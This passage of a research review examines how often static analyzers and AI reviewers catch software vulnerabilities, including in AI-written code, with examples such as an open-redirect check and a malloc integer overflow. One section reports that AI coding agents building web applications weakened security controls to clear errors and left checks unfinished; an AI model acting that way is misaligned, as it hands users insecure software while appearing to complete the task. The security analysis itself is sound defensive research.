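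Weighting by harm made the tools look worse in the attack study and better in the audit study. One reason is that Chaliasos and colleagues ran the tools as they were, while Groce and colleagues assumed a skilled user who writes the right properties and will read through false alarms. Static analysis alone, which needs no such properties, could plausibly have caught only nine of the 27. The studies also measured harm differently. An auditor rates how much damage a flaw could do, but the amount stolen depends on how much money the contract held when somebody attacked it, so a few large thefts can make up most of the total.

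### The share that can be stated

A reasonable estimate is that static analyzers usefully report 10% to 40% of the known vulnerabilities in released software that people wrote in C, C++ or Java. The upper end comes from three studies that ran several tools together and counted reports of roughly the right kind, or did something close to that. They found 36%, 38.8% and 43%. The lower end comes from Hassler and colleagues, who read the reports and were left with 11%. Charoenwet and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which seven Java analyzers caught 12.7% when they had to name the right type of vulnerability. Single tools mostly fall between 10% and 30%.

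The lower half of the range is probably closer to what a reviewer would experience, because only Hassler and colleagues checked whether someone reading the reports would find the flaw. But that was a single check, covering memory errors in seven programs. If any warning in the right function counts, one good tool catches about 50% of flaws, and several together catch 70% to 78%. The share for the smart-contract attacks was 9%.

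More research could narrow this range but probably couldn't reduce it to one number, because the rate depends on which flaws a program has. The smart-contract tools caught 85% of the reentrancy attacks and none of the others. If half of the 127 attacks had used reentrancy, the same tools would have caught more than 40% of the total. In Lipp and colleagues' study, all six analyzers together correctly classified only one in seven of the flaws in one class and one in twelve in another, but did much better on the memory errors that made up most of the data.

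Most research on analyzers doesn't try to measure what share of flaws they catch. Hermann and colleagues found that only 39 of the papers in their survey reported a detection rate, and 43 reported what share of the warnings were correct. The evaluations in 182 papers included a demonstration that the tool could find some vulnerabilities, with no statistics beyond a count. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a shortage of code with labeled flaws may be the reason.

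A team can get a more relevant figure by running the analyzer on old versions of its own software that contain flaws it has since repaired. It would then read the reports near each flaw to judge whether they would have led anyone to it. Running the same rules on the repaired versions would show whether those reports go away once the flaw is fixed.

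## Whether the share differs for code written by AI

Published detection rates for AI-written code range from almost zero to more than 90%, compared with 10% to 40% for ordinary software. Most of the spread for AI-written code comes from how researchers choose the programming tasks. AI authorship seems to change which kinds of flaw are common, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it makes flaws harder to detect with catalogs of known patterns.

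### 1,080 programs labeled by people

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) examined 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o wrote for 108 tasks. Code for each task is prone to one weakness from CWE's list of the 25 most dangerous. GPT-4o criticized and revised its own code before giving a final version. One reviewer then checked every program for its task's weakness, and a second checked a tenth of the programs and almost always agreed with the first. They judged 39% of the programs vulnerable.

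CodeQL classified 80% of the programs as secure and Semgrep 60%, compared with 61% for the reviewers. Semgrep's figure was close to the reviewers' only because its false positives and missed vulnerabilities roughly cancelled out. It flagged about 430 programs, roughly half of them wrongly, and missed nearly 200 of the 420 that were vulnerable.

| Flagged by | Detection rate | Share of flagged programs that were vulnerable |
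|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both | 30% | 76% |

These figures imply that Semgrep and CodeQL together flagged about 58% of the vulnerable programs, only four percentage points more than Semgrep alone. They also imply that about 30% of the programs that passed both tools were vulnerable.

The detection rates are higher than most single tools achieve on ordinary software. This may be because the programs are short and the weaknesses are among the best known, which gives tool makers strong reason to write rules for them.

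One of the programs that both tools passed was meant to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com, much like the imaginary shop's login page. Its check could still let through an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com`, which leads to evil.com because browsers treat the part before the @ as a user name. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure, but it found and fixed the problem once the researchers mentioned "open redirect risks".

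Other studies have used a single analyzer to estimate how much AI-written code is secure. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) ran CodeQL on 7,703 GitHub files whose comments credit an AI tool, and found no CWE-labeled flaw in 87.9% of them. If CodeQL performed as it did on the labeled programs, about two-thirds of the 12.1% it flagged, or 8% of all the files, would have real flaws, and these would make up 34% of the flawed files. The true share of flawed files would then be about 24%, twice what CodeQL reported. These rates may not hold for everyday files, so 24% is only an illustration, but an estimate from one scanner could easily be that far off.

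### Programs that passed two scanners

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran the analyzers Semgrep and Bandit on 1,355 Python samples. At least one tool flagged 701 of them, and the study started from the 654 that passed both.

An AI agent then read the 654 samples and suspected 394 flaws in 235 of them. A second agent wrote attacks for each suspected flaw and ran them in an isolated environment. It made five attempts per flaw, and a flaw counted as confirmed only if at least three succeeded. The second agent confirmed 120 flaws and partly confirmed another 20. These 140 flaws were in 95 samples, or 14.5% of those that had passed. The fully confirmed flaws were in 83 samples, or 12.7%.

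The 14.5% is not the share of flaws that the scanners missed. If all 701 flagged samples were flawed, and the 95 were the only flawed ones among the rest, the scanners would have caught 88% of the flawed samples. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the 701 were surely false alarms and the agents probably overlooked some flaws. The second agent never attacked the 419 samples in which the first had suspected nothing.

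Every flaw the agents confirmed had a name in CWE. The first agent had to look up MITRE's definition of a weakness before reporting a flaw of that type. The agent could therefore use the catalog to name flaws in the same programs where the scanners had failed using it as a set of rules.

The scanners never reported some kinds of confirmed flaw in any of the 1,355 samples. One was CWE-338, the use of predictable random numbers for security, for example in a password-reset code. The agents confirmed it 15 times. Part of this gap may come from labeling, because Bandit reported some flaws under CWE-330, a broader entry for weak randomness. The scanners also never reported missing authorization or passwords scrambled by a method too easy to reverse by guessing, among others.

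The study is weaker evidence about AI-written code than its title suggests. The researchers describe only one collection, of 424 samples, as written by a language model, and its code is deliberately vulnerable. That collection supplied 12 of the 120 confirmed flaws. Another 106 came from RedCode, a set of risky programs for testing AI agents. The same small model, GPT-5.4 nano, both suspected the flaws and confirmed them, so it may have repeated its own mistakes, and no person checked the results. The most frequently confirmed flaws were also easy to demonstrate, such as code that uses up a computer's memory.

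### An overflow that six tools missed

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) report the lowest detection rate. They gave 50 security-sensitive programming requests to five models, which produced 250 programs. Their own tool, COBALT, looks for suspicious patterns in code and passes them to a solver. For 90 of the programs, the solver found values that would cause a fault.

None of six widely used analyzers, including CodeQL and Semgrep, detected any of the 90 flaws that the solver had found. Two were counted as catches only because Semgrep flagged a risky text-handling function in the same programs.

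The typical flaw takes very little code. This C program allocates memory for `n` four-byte integers and then reads them in.

```c
int *numbers = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
    numbers[i] = read_number();
```

`malloc` reserves the number of bytes it is given, here `n` times 4. In 32-bit arithmetic, a result can't be larger than 2³² − 1, and anything above that wraps around to start again from zero. Suppose `n` is 2³⁰ + 1, or 1,073,741,825. Then

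4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4,

which wraps around to 4. The program reserves four bytes, enough for one number, and then tries to store more than a billion. The second number already lands outside the reserved memory. To prevent this, the program can reject any `n` greater than the largest allowed size divided by four.

An analyzer that follows data from a source to a sink can determine little here, because the code doesn't show where `n` comes from. A rule could instead flag every unchecked multiplication in a `malloc` call, but C programs contain many of these, and most are harmless.

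Blain and Noiseux call the 90 flaws formally proven, but the solver treated `n` as a free 32-bit value. It therefore proved that some value causes the overflow, but not that an attacker could supply that value. In a complete program, an earlier check might limit `n` to 1,000. The example also depends on 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers would do this multiplication in 64 bits, where the result doesn't wrap around, and the program would request about four gigabytes. Blain and Noiseux tested seven of their findings by running the code and made the code fail in six cases, but they chose which seven to test.

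The 88 misses are also a poor guide to AI-written code in general. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind COBALT, and their study used COBALT to determine what counted as a flaw. Most of the 90 programs contain overflows like this one, so the result mostly measures whether the analyzers can detect a single pattern. The 22 programs in Python must have a different flaw, because Python's whole numbers don't wrap around. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which weren't the strongest available even when the study came out.

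CWE has long had entries for integer overflow and miscalculated buffer sizes, and COBALT itself begins by matching patterns, so the result is also not evidence against catalogs themselves. COBALT's advantage is a rule backed by arithmetic, which other tools could copy.

When Blain and Noiseux asked each model to review the security of its own flawed programs, the models identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. The test included no sound programs, so it doesn't measure how often the models would have raised a false alarm.

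### The same analyzers on three benchmarks

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, show how much the results depend on the choice of tasks. They had three models write Python programs for three benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and ran the analyzers Semgrep and Bandit on the programs. Each benchmark has its own way of deciding whether a program is secure, without using the analyzers. The table covers only programs that worked and leaves out one model's BaxBench results because only 12 of its programs worked.

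| Benchmark | Tasks | Test of security | Insecure programs flagged | All programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Aimed at CWE's top 25, often with no telltale pattern in the code | Security tests | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| BaxBench | Server software for web applications | Real attacks on the running program | 32–42% | 34–37% |
| RiskyPy | Kept only if an analyzer had flagged a model's solution | An AI judge | 80–94% | 76–90% |

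The detection rate goes from about 5% on SecEvalPlus to as much as 94% on RiskyPy, with the same analyzers and the same models. A researcher who used only one of the two would conclude either that catalog tools are nearly useless on AI-written code or that they catch almost everything, depending on which one they used.

Both conclusions would be misleading, because within each benchmark the analyzers flagged insecure programs about as often as other programs. On RiskyPy, they flagged 94% of one model's insecure programs, but they also flagged 90% of all its programs. On BaxBench, the most common warning was about a network setting that the task required, so a flagged program often had a different flaw from the one the tool reported.

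The RiskyPy figures are also less certain than the others. When two experts labeled 50 of its programs by hand, they agreed on only 33. The AI judge agreed with each of them somewhat more often than they agreed with each other.

The 15% that Rahman and colleagues measured in the *SPLASH* study falls inside this range, as do the rates from the labeled programs. None of these rates applies to AI-written code in general, because each depends on how many of a benchmark's tasks tend to produce flaws with a visible pattern, such as a dangerous function call, and how many tend to produce a missing check.

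### What benchmarks built from CWE leave out

Most of these benchmarks start from the CWE catalog. Someone picks an entry, writes a task in which a careless programmer would probably make that mistake, and then writes a test for it or asks a reviewer to look for it. These benchmarks therefore count only known classes of flaw, so they can't measure what share of the flaws in AI-written code lies outside the catalog.

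Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers checked each program only for the weakness its task invited, so a program they labeled secure could have had other catalogued weaknesses that went uncounted. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, show how common this could be. They gave 81 prompts, each aimed at one of 12 CWEs, to seven AI tools and checked all 567 resulting programs for all 12. The most common weakness was exposure of sensitive information, with 381 reports, most of them in programs written for prompts aimed at other weaknesses. In more than two-thirds of the 381, the program had left a web framework's debugging mode on, which can let a visitor run code on the server.

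The same study shows how much the results can depend on the detector. CodeQL found no flaws for six of the 12 CWEs, but its queries didn't cover three of those six. Morkonda and colleagues then used GPT-4o to look for all six, which produced 436 reports of flaws, or 44% of the study's total. Some of these may be false alarms. For instance, the 51 reports of SQL injection seem to include programs that already kept the value separate from the command.

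Benchmark tasks are also small. Most ask for one function or one file, with no other users, payment history or older code to stay consistent with. A task like this can expose a missing password check, but not a failure to add a new check to the rest of an application. Someone working through a list of CWEs is also unlikely to think of asking for a refund function and testing whether the same refund can be requested twice.

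The number of tasks in each category also affects the totals. In the main part of their study, Blain and Noiseux gave seven models 100 prompts in each of five categories and reported that 55.8% of the 3,500 programs were vulnerable. The rate was 87% for integer arithmetic and 67% for memory allocation, but only 25% for cryptography. Without the arithmetic and memory prompts, the overall rate would have been about 42%. That figure is probably more relevant to a web developer who never writes C.

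### Flaws in whole applications

Deployed applications are a better place to look for missing authorization and broken business rules. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) covers 200 web applications, picked at random from 984 that were open to the public. People had built them by describing what they wanted to an AI agent, and AI had written at least 90% of the code in each one.

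Two AI coding agents audited each application, once with each of two sets of security instructions. Their 800 reports contained 11,150 findings, many of them duplicates. The researchers merged the duplicates and discarded findings that didn't hold up. Two of the researchers then reviewed the rest by hand and kept only those both considered exploitable. This left 1,186 vulnerabilities, in 91% of the applications.

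| OWASP category | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 28.6% |
| Injection | 199 | 16.8% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 14.8% |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 9.4% |
| Misconfiguration | 108 | 9.1% |
| Supply chain failures | 73 | 6.2% |
| Insecure design | 62 | 5.2% |
| The other three | 117 | 9.9% |

Each of these flaws belongs to a known class, if only because the researchers assigned it to an OWASP category. But source-to-sink rules are best suited to injection, which accounts for only a sixth of the flaws. Access control, authentication and insecure design together make up nearly half. To detect many of these, a tool would need information about who should be allowed to do what in that application.

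In one application, the AI had written a check for a secret key and applied it to a new group of functions, but 11 older functions still accepted requests from anyone. In another, the login function looked up the user's email address and logged them in without checking a password, though a comment said to add that check later. Neither program contains a dangerous command for a rule to match. A reviewer could spot the first flaw by comparing the old functions with the new ones, and the second by reading the comment.

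Deng and colleagues traced 110 of the vulnerabilities to security changes that the AI had made in one place but not in others, 100 to attempts to fix an error by weakening a security control, and 50 to unfinished work like the missing password check. People make these mistakes too, but an AI agent that loses track of earlier decisions may make them more often. The typical application took about eight days to build, which left little time for anyone to notice the vulnerabilities.

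Broken business rules seem rare in this data, since most would fall under insecure design. That may partly be because the auditors' instructions were largely security checks for particular web technologies, which wouldn't help an agent work out what a shop owes its customers. However, two outside security researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the earlier results and found nothing new. This is some evidence that the auditors missed little, although the researchers may have had the same blind spots.

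The study didn't measure what share of the 1,186 vulnerabilities an ordinary analyzer would have caught. *Design Flaws in AI Generated Code* (Stiefel, 2026), published on a security company's website, gives the only direct figure for design flaws, from a much smaller experiment. An AI assistant completed 20 programming tasks for a fictional company, and six of the results had design flaws that static analysis couldn't detect. In one, a request for a sign-up page produced code that made every new user an administrator. Twenty tasks are far too few to estimate a general rate, and the security company sells an alternative to ordinary analyzers.

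### Human and AI code under the same scanner

To see whether AI authorship matters, we need to compare human and AI code for the same task. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions from open-source projects, had three AI models write each one from its description, and ran Semgrep on all the versions. The table shows the share of functions in which Semgrep reported a security flaw.

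| Language | People | OpenAI models | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The AI versions triggered more reports in Python and Java, while the results in C were mixed. The kinds of flaw differed too. In Python, the OpenAI model's code had six times as many reports of operating system command injection as human-written code, but far fewer of unhandled errors. In C, human-written code had the most buffer overflows and the most high-severity reports.

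The human C functions were also longer, averaging 26 lines compared with 11 for the AI versions. Averaged over the three models, the AI versions had more reports per line than the human ones, including more high-severity reports. Improta and colleagues suspect that the AI versions are shorter partly because they leave out error handling and input checks. If so, a short function with no reports may still lack error handling or checks that it needs.

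Human-written and AI-written code matched a similar range of catalog entries. In Python, for example, the human functions matched 45 different CWEs and the AI versions 43 to 45. AI authorship changed how often each kind of flaw appeared but introduced few new kinds, at least among those that Semgrep can detect.

Studies of code in real projects find smaller differences, or differences in the opposite direction. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) counted 10.04 CodeQL warnings per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 in matched human code. The most common warnings in both groups were about unused code, which has a CWE number but is rarely a security problem. The rate of high-risk warnings was about the same in both groups. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that vulnerabilities introduced by AI were about as severe as those introduced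 by people. Attackers could reach 86.8% of the AI vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones, perhaps because people use AI more for network programming.

However, comparisons based on an analyzer's reports can't show whether the share differs, because the reports leave out the flaws the analyzer misses. Suppose Semgrep flags 20 flawed functions written by a person and 20 written by a model. The two look equally secure whether each wrote 100 flawed functions or the person wrote 100 and the model wrote 200.

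### Authorship or sampling

The best argument that tools catch a smaller share of the flaws in AI-written code is that models tend to leave things out. Rahman and colleagues attributed most of the flaws that analyzers missed to omissions, and the applications that Deng and colleagues audited had many missing checks. Obvious flaws may also become rarer as AI companies train their models to avoid them. In Morkonda and colleagues' study, Amazon's coding assistant was the only one of the seven that never left debugging mode on, and they suspect Amazon designed it that way. If models stop making the mistakes that rules can catch, the detection rate will fall even as the code improves.

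But people leave out checks too. Missing logic or input checks were the most common cause of the smart-contract attacks discussed earlier, and broken access control is first on OWASP's list for web applications in general. When Lunghi and colleagues changed only the benchmark, the detection rate changed by a factor of about 20, probably much more than authorship would change it. The very low rates for AI-written code therefore depend more on the tasks that researchers chose than on who wrote the programs.

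A model's repeated mistakes could still make the detection rate less stable than it is for human code. In *Broken by Default*, one missing rule accounted for most of the misses. Adding that rule might raise the detection rate a lot, but the rate could fall again if a later model repeats a different mistake.

A better study would give people and models the same tasks, find the flaws through attacks or security tests, and only then run the analyzers. Improta and colleagues had matched pairs of functions but used Semgrep to find the flaws. Lunghi and colleagues had independent security tests but no human-written programs.

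## Whether a list helps or narrows the reviewer

An analyzer applies every rule it has, however many there are, but people and language models have limited attention, and a list affects where they direct it. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, give the usual reason for handing reviewers a checklist. A checklist collects lessons from earlier inspections, so it can focus reviewers and suggest ways to find faults. Critics worry that reviewers will look for little beyond what is on the list.

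In experiments so far, general lists of flaws have helped reviewers little. Telling a reviewer which rule a particular program must obey has helped much more. There is little evidence that lists hurt reviews, though few studies have looked for harm.

### OpenAI's three objections

When OpenAI built its AI bug finder, it chose not to start the agent from a static analyzer's report. OpenAI gives three reasons.

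An analyzer's report could narrow an agent's search too early. The report shows where a tool has already looked, and an agent that starts there may spend most of its effort in the same places, thinking in the same terms. For example, an agent that starts from a report of an SQL injection in a refund function might confirm the flaw and suggest a repair, but never check what happens if a customer requests the refund twice.

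The agent may also adopt the analyzer's assumptions about which data is safe and which checks work. If the analyzer counts the shop's allowlist check as a sanitizer, it won't report the redirect, and the agent may take that as a sign that the redirect is safe. Even when the analyzer does report something, OpenAI fears that the agent will "confirm or dismiss" it instead of investigating.

The last objection is that giving the agent a report at the start makes it hard to tell which flaws it would have found by itself. OpenAI wants to know this so it can improve the agent, but a team that only wants its software repaired has less reason to care.

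OpenAI offers no measurements for these objections, and it accepts that an analyzer's findings can help with narrow, known kinds of flaw. A team could avoid all three problems by running the agent first and bringing in the analyzer's report afterward. The objections apply less directly to a checklist, which doesn't show the agent where a tool has searched. But a checklist could still narrow the agent's search to certain kinds of flaw.

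### Inspections by people

Researchers have tested this kind of narrowing on people since the 1990s. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 graduate students inspect requirements documents, which describe what a planned system must do. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The reviewers worked in teams of three. One document, for a car's cruise control, had 31 pages and 26 known faults. The other, for a system that monitors water levels in a steam plant, had 24 pages and 42 known faults. None of the faults had been planted.

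The experiment compared three methods:

- **Ad hoc:** Reviewers got a list of general types of fault, such as missing functionality and ambiguous information, but no further help.
- **Checklist:** Reviewers got detailed questions about those types of fault, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?"
- **Scenario:** Each reviewer got a procedure for finding one class of fault, and the members of a team got different procedures.

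For the web shop, a checklist might include the question "Does each function check its inputs?" A scenario might include instructions to find every function that sends money, write down what it reads beforehand and what it records afterward, and work out what happens if the same request arrives twice. A reviewer could answer yes to the checklist question and miss the double refund, but would probably find it by following the scenario.

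Among both students and professionals, checklist reviewers did no better than ad hoc ones. The scenario teams found more faults, and Porter, Votta and Basili reported an improvement of roughly 35%. According to a summary on the University of Maryland's website, scenario reviewers were better at finding the faults their procedure targeted and no worse at finding others. This is evidence against the worry that a list narrows what reviewers find, because the scenario reviewers had the narrowest assignments.

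Every group in the experiment had a list, since even the ad hoc reviewers knew the types of fault to look for. The experiment therefore shows that detailed questions added nothing to a short list, but it doesn't show that the short list was useless. Teams that started with scenarios also had to keep using them in the second round, so Porter and Votta couldn't rule out that those teams were better at reviewing. Most of each document was in a formal notation, which may have made the procedures easier to follow than they would be for a document in ordinary prose.

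Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, found no evidence that scenarios worked better than the other methods, although the Maryland summary describes later replications as consistent with the original.

### Security checklists and test scripts

In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested security checklists in code review through an online experiment with 150 participants, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the change under review.

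Given this result, when a study compares reviewers who have a security checklist with reviewers who have no instructions, we may credit the checklist with an improvement that one sentence about security would have produced. The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the checklist itself, but that benefit would be small compared with the effect of asking reviewers to look for security problems.

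A test script is also a kind of list, because it tells the tester what to try and what should happen. Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2007) compared scripted with exploratory testing in *Defect Detection Efficiency*. Each of 79 advanced students tested an open-source program in two 90-minute sessions, one with scripts they had written beforehand and one without. The students found about the same number of defects with both methods, and the defects were similar in kind and severity. But they made more false reports when they used scripts, and the 90 minutes didn't include the time they had spent writing the scripts.

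So the scripts didn't noticeably narrow what the students found, but they didn't help either. Elder and colleagues' comparison of security testing was more favorable to exploration, which found more severe vulnerabilities, though in only one system.

### Anthropic's 21 logic flaws

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested a much more specific kind of help. The researchers collected 21 logic flaws discovered between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, three in the compression program zstd, and one in Brotli, another compression program.

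In the tests described in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before the flaw was fixed. In the "blind" trials, it had to work out for itself which invariants the program should obey. In the "informed" trials, the researchers told it which invariant the flaw broke.

The model used four methods. In agentic code review, it read the code and looked for flaws. It also tried to prove informally that the code was correct, and each failure pointed to a possible flaw, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*. In the other two methods, it assisted a fuzzer and directed a symbolic execution engine, which runs a program on symbols instead of actual inputs and uses a solver to find inputs that produce a given result.

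To get credit, the model had to supply an input for which the flawed and repaired versions gave different results. It had three runs per flaw, with up to 1,000 inputs in each, and one success was enough. It didn't have to explain the flaw, because Anthropic assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning.

| Method | Flaws found blind | Flaws found when informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
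| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

In the informed symbolic execution trials, the model identified 13 flaws while reading the source code, but the engine confirmed only two. Antipov (2026) credits the method with all 13 in the Russian news report *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*.

Knowing the invariant helped the reviewer find nine more flaws in code review and 13 more in the proofs, or roughly half of the 21 in the set. With so few flaws, the difference between 11 and 8 found in the blind trials could easily be luck, but the improvement from 11 to 20 in code review probably isn't.

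A general catalog wouldn't have supplied those invariants, just as it wouldn't contain the web shop's refund rule. However, the model never received a general catalog in the experiment, so the results don't show how much one would have helped.

The invariant helped the fuzzer very little, although the fuzzer could have used it as an oracle. Triggering the flaws in Anthropic's set may have required inputs that a fuzzer rarely generates, or the model may have written poor checks.

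### How much the hint was really worth

A team would probably gain less from listing its own invariants than the informed trials suggest. Anthropic's researchers knew which invariant to supply because they already knew the flaw. By supplying it, they also told the model that the program broke this rule somewhere. A team's own list might contain 50 rules, 48 of which the program obeys, and the reviewer would have to test them all.

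The blind trials also undercount what the model found. Antipov reports that, across all models and methods, the experiment turned up 316 other flaws in the old versions of these programs. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to the developers. A blind run that found one of the 316 but missed the flaw in the test set scored zero. The hint therefore helped partly by indicating which flaw the researchers wanted.

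The hint may also matter less for stronger models. Anthropic gave nine models the blind code review task, with these results for five of them:

| Model | Flaws found blind, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 15 |

By this measure, a hint could help Mythos 5.2 find at most six more flaws, compared with ten for Mythos 5. But some of the improvement may come from memory, because the newer models remembered some of the flaws when Anthropic asked about them without showing any code.

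Anthropic also looked for new flaws, and two of the targets had a clear rule from the start. The Linux kernel runs small programs called eBPF programs, and a component called the verifier is supposed to reject any that are unsafe. Claude used informal proofs to find more than 100 ways the verifier fell short. In one, which had been there since 2020, the verifier applied a rule about pointers that are never zero to a comparison of only 32 bits. This allowed a dangerous memory read that could give a local user more control over the machine.

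Similarly, the programming language Rust is meant to guarantee that code not marked "unsafe" never accesses invalid memory. Claude tried to prove this and found dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it. Faisal writes that the flaw behind that program had been in the compiler for more than seven years. In both searches, the software had a clear guarantee for the model to test, which few web shops have.

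General catalogs could have helped with some of the other new flaws. Apple attributed one flaw in macOS to a race condition, in which the result depends on the order of events. Another, in the open hardware security module Caliptra, let an attacker replace the firmware after the module checked it but before it loaded. Both patterns have been in CWE for years, and a reviewer with that list would have had reason to ask what could change between a check and the action that relies on it.

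### AI reviewers with a catalog or a procedure

Researchers could compare the kinds of help directly by giving one AI reviewer the same code with a CWE list, with project-specific rules, and with neither. Existing studies cover parts of this comparison.

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction*, ran seven open models three times each, asking them to name the CWE weakness in Python functions from two collections. The most consistent model named the same weakness all three times for 82% of the functions in one collection, while the least consistent did so for 8% in the other. A catalog like CWE gives a model names for what it finds but doesn't make it as repeatable as an analyzer, so the model's CWE reports are harder to write into a contract.

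The study's two analyzers, CodeQL and Semgrep, reported no weakness for more than half of the functions. When they did report any, the correct one was among them 72% of the time for CodeQL and 50% for Semgrep. Most of the models did better overall, though the study didn't test how well they would find flaws without CWE.

Naming a kind of flaw is sometimes enough for a reviewer to find it. GPT-4o detected the faulty redirect check in Firouzi and Ghafari's study once they mentioned "open redirect risks". But they already knew what was wrong with that program. A prompt that mentioned all 956 weaknesses in CWE would be a much weaker hint.

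Another option is to give the reviewer a fixed procedure. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether two patches to a program would pass the same tests, without running them. Some trials used a template that made the model state what each patch changes and trace what each test would do before reaching a conclusion. The template didn't list any kinds of flaw to look for.

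In one example, two patches to the web framework Django are both meant to print the last two digits of a year. One calls a function named `format`. Without the template, the model treated this as Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the name and found that Django defines its own `format`, which takes a date and would fail on a number.

On 170 difficult pairs, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model took nearly three times as many steps. Most of the gain came from pairs that were equivalent. The percentages imply that the model correctly recognized 93 of 100 equivalent pairs with the template, up from 78, and 58 of 70 pairs that gave different results, up from 55. The template mainly prevented false alarms. It helped the model less in noticing real differences, which is closer to what a reviewer looking for flaws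 needs.

### Lists made for one program

Some teams already write rules for their AI reviewers. LogicStar (2026) compared the bug finder it sells with Claude Code on LogicStar's own codebase. In one arm of the test, Claude Code received knowledge of the codebase and rules that LogicStar had generated. LogicStar says its product still found twice as many unique high-impact bugs, at less than a third of the cost per bug. The company was testing its own product, and this headline comparison doesn't show whether the rules improved Claude Code.

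An AI can also write the list, as in CODE-AUGUR and the property-based testing by Maaz and colleagues. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* notes that CODE-AUGUR outperformed systems including ATLANTIS, which won a US government competition for automated bug finders. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the list.

CODE-AUGUR reduces the risk that an assumption will mislead the reviewer by having a fuzzer try to break each one. An AI reviewer that only receives a list of rules lacks this protection. If another AI inferred the rules from faulty code, the reviewer might confirm that the code obeys them and stop there. A wrong rule written for one program could narrow the search more than a general catalog would, because it looks like a statement of what the program's owners want.

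It is probably safest to use several reviewers. Some would search without a list, and the others would each get a different rule or procedure, much like the members of a scenario team. This costs far less with AI reviewers than with people. If the reviewers don't see one another's findings, it is also clear which flaws the unguided ones found on their own. This addresses OpenAI's worry about measurement.

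## Estimating the flaws that every method missed

A clean report can mean that a program has no flaws or that the reviewer missed them all. Suppose a tool has a 30% chance of catching each flaw, which is within the range estimated earlier for analyzers on ordinary software. If a program contains one flaw, the tool will report nothing 70% of the time. If it contains five, and the tool catches each one independently, it will still report nothing 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If the tool has no rule that covers a flaw, it will always miss that flaw.

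*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an AI auditor that repeatedly checked the same eight files, with repairs after each round, until it found nothing in round nine. The paper recommends waiting for two clean rounds in a row in future, because an AI auditor's results vary and one clean round may be luck. But repeating the audit won't reveal a flaw that the auditor always overlooks.

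A different test of the same code can find flaws that an earlier test missed, because running every line of a function doesn't put it in every possible state. Google (2024) describes a function in cJSON, a library that reads data files, that already had a human-written fuzz test. An AI-written test of that function found another vulnerability.

A report that lists some flaws may also be incomplete. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that contained one each, but only 39% in files that contained nine. The models tested tended to stop after finding a few. Newer models may be less prone to this, but a short list could still mean that the reviewer stopped early.

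### Counting by overlap

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If a quarter of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. *“Not Used Elsewhere” Is Not “Unused” in a Lean Formalization* (2026) reports that Eick and colleagues applied the method to software inspections in 1992, treating the defects each inspector found as a catch.

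Suppose a program has *N* flaws. One search finds *n₁* of them, another finds *n₂*, and *m* flaws are on both lists. If the second search is just as likely to find a flaw that the first one found as a flaw that it missed, then its share of the first list should be about the same as its share of all the flaws:

m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N, and therefore N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

For example, one reviewer of the web shop's code finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, and six flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found, so she probably found about half of all the flaws. Since she found 10, the total is probably about 20. The two lists contain 16 different flaws, so about four remain.

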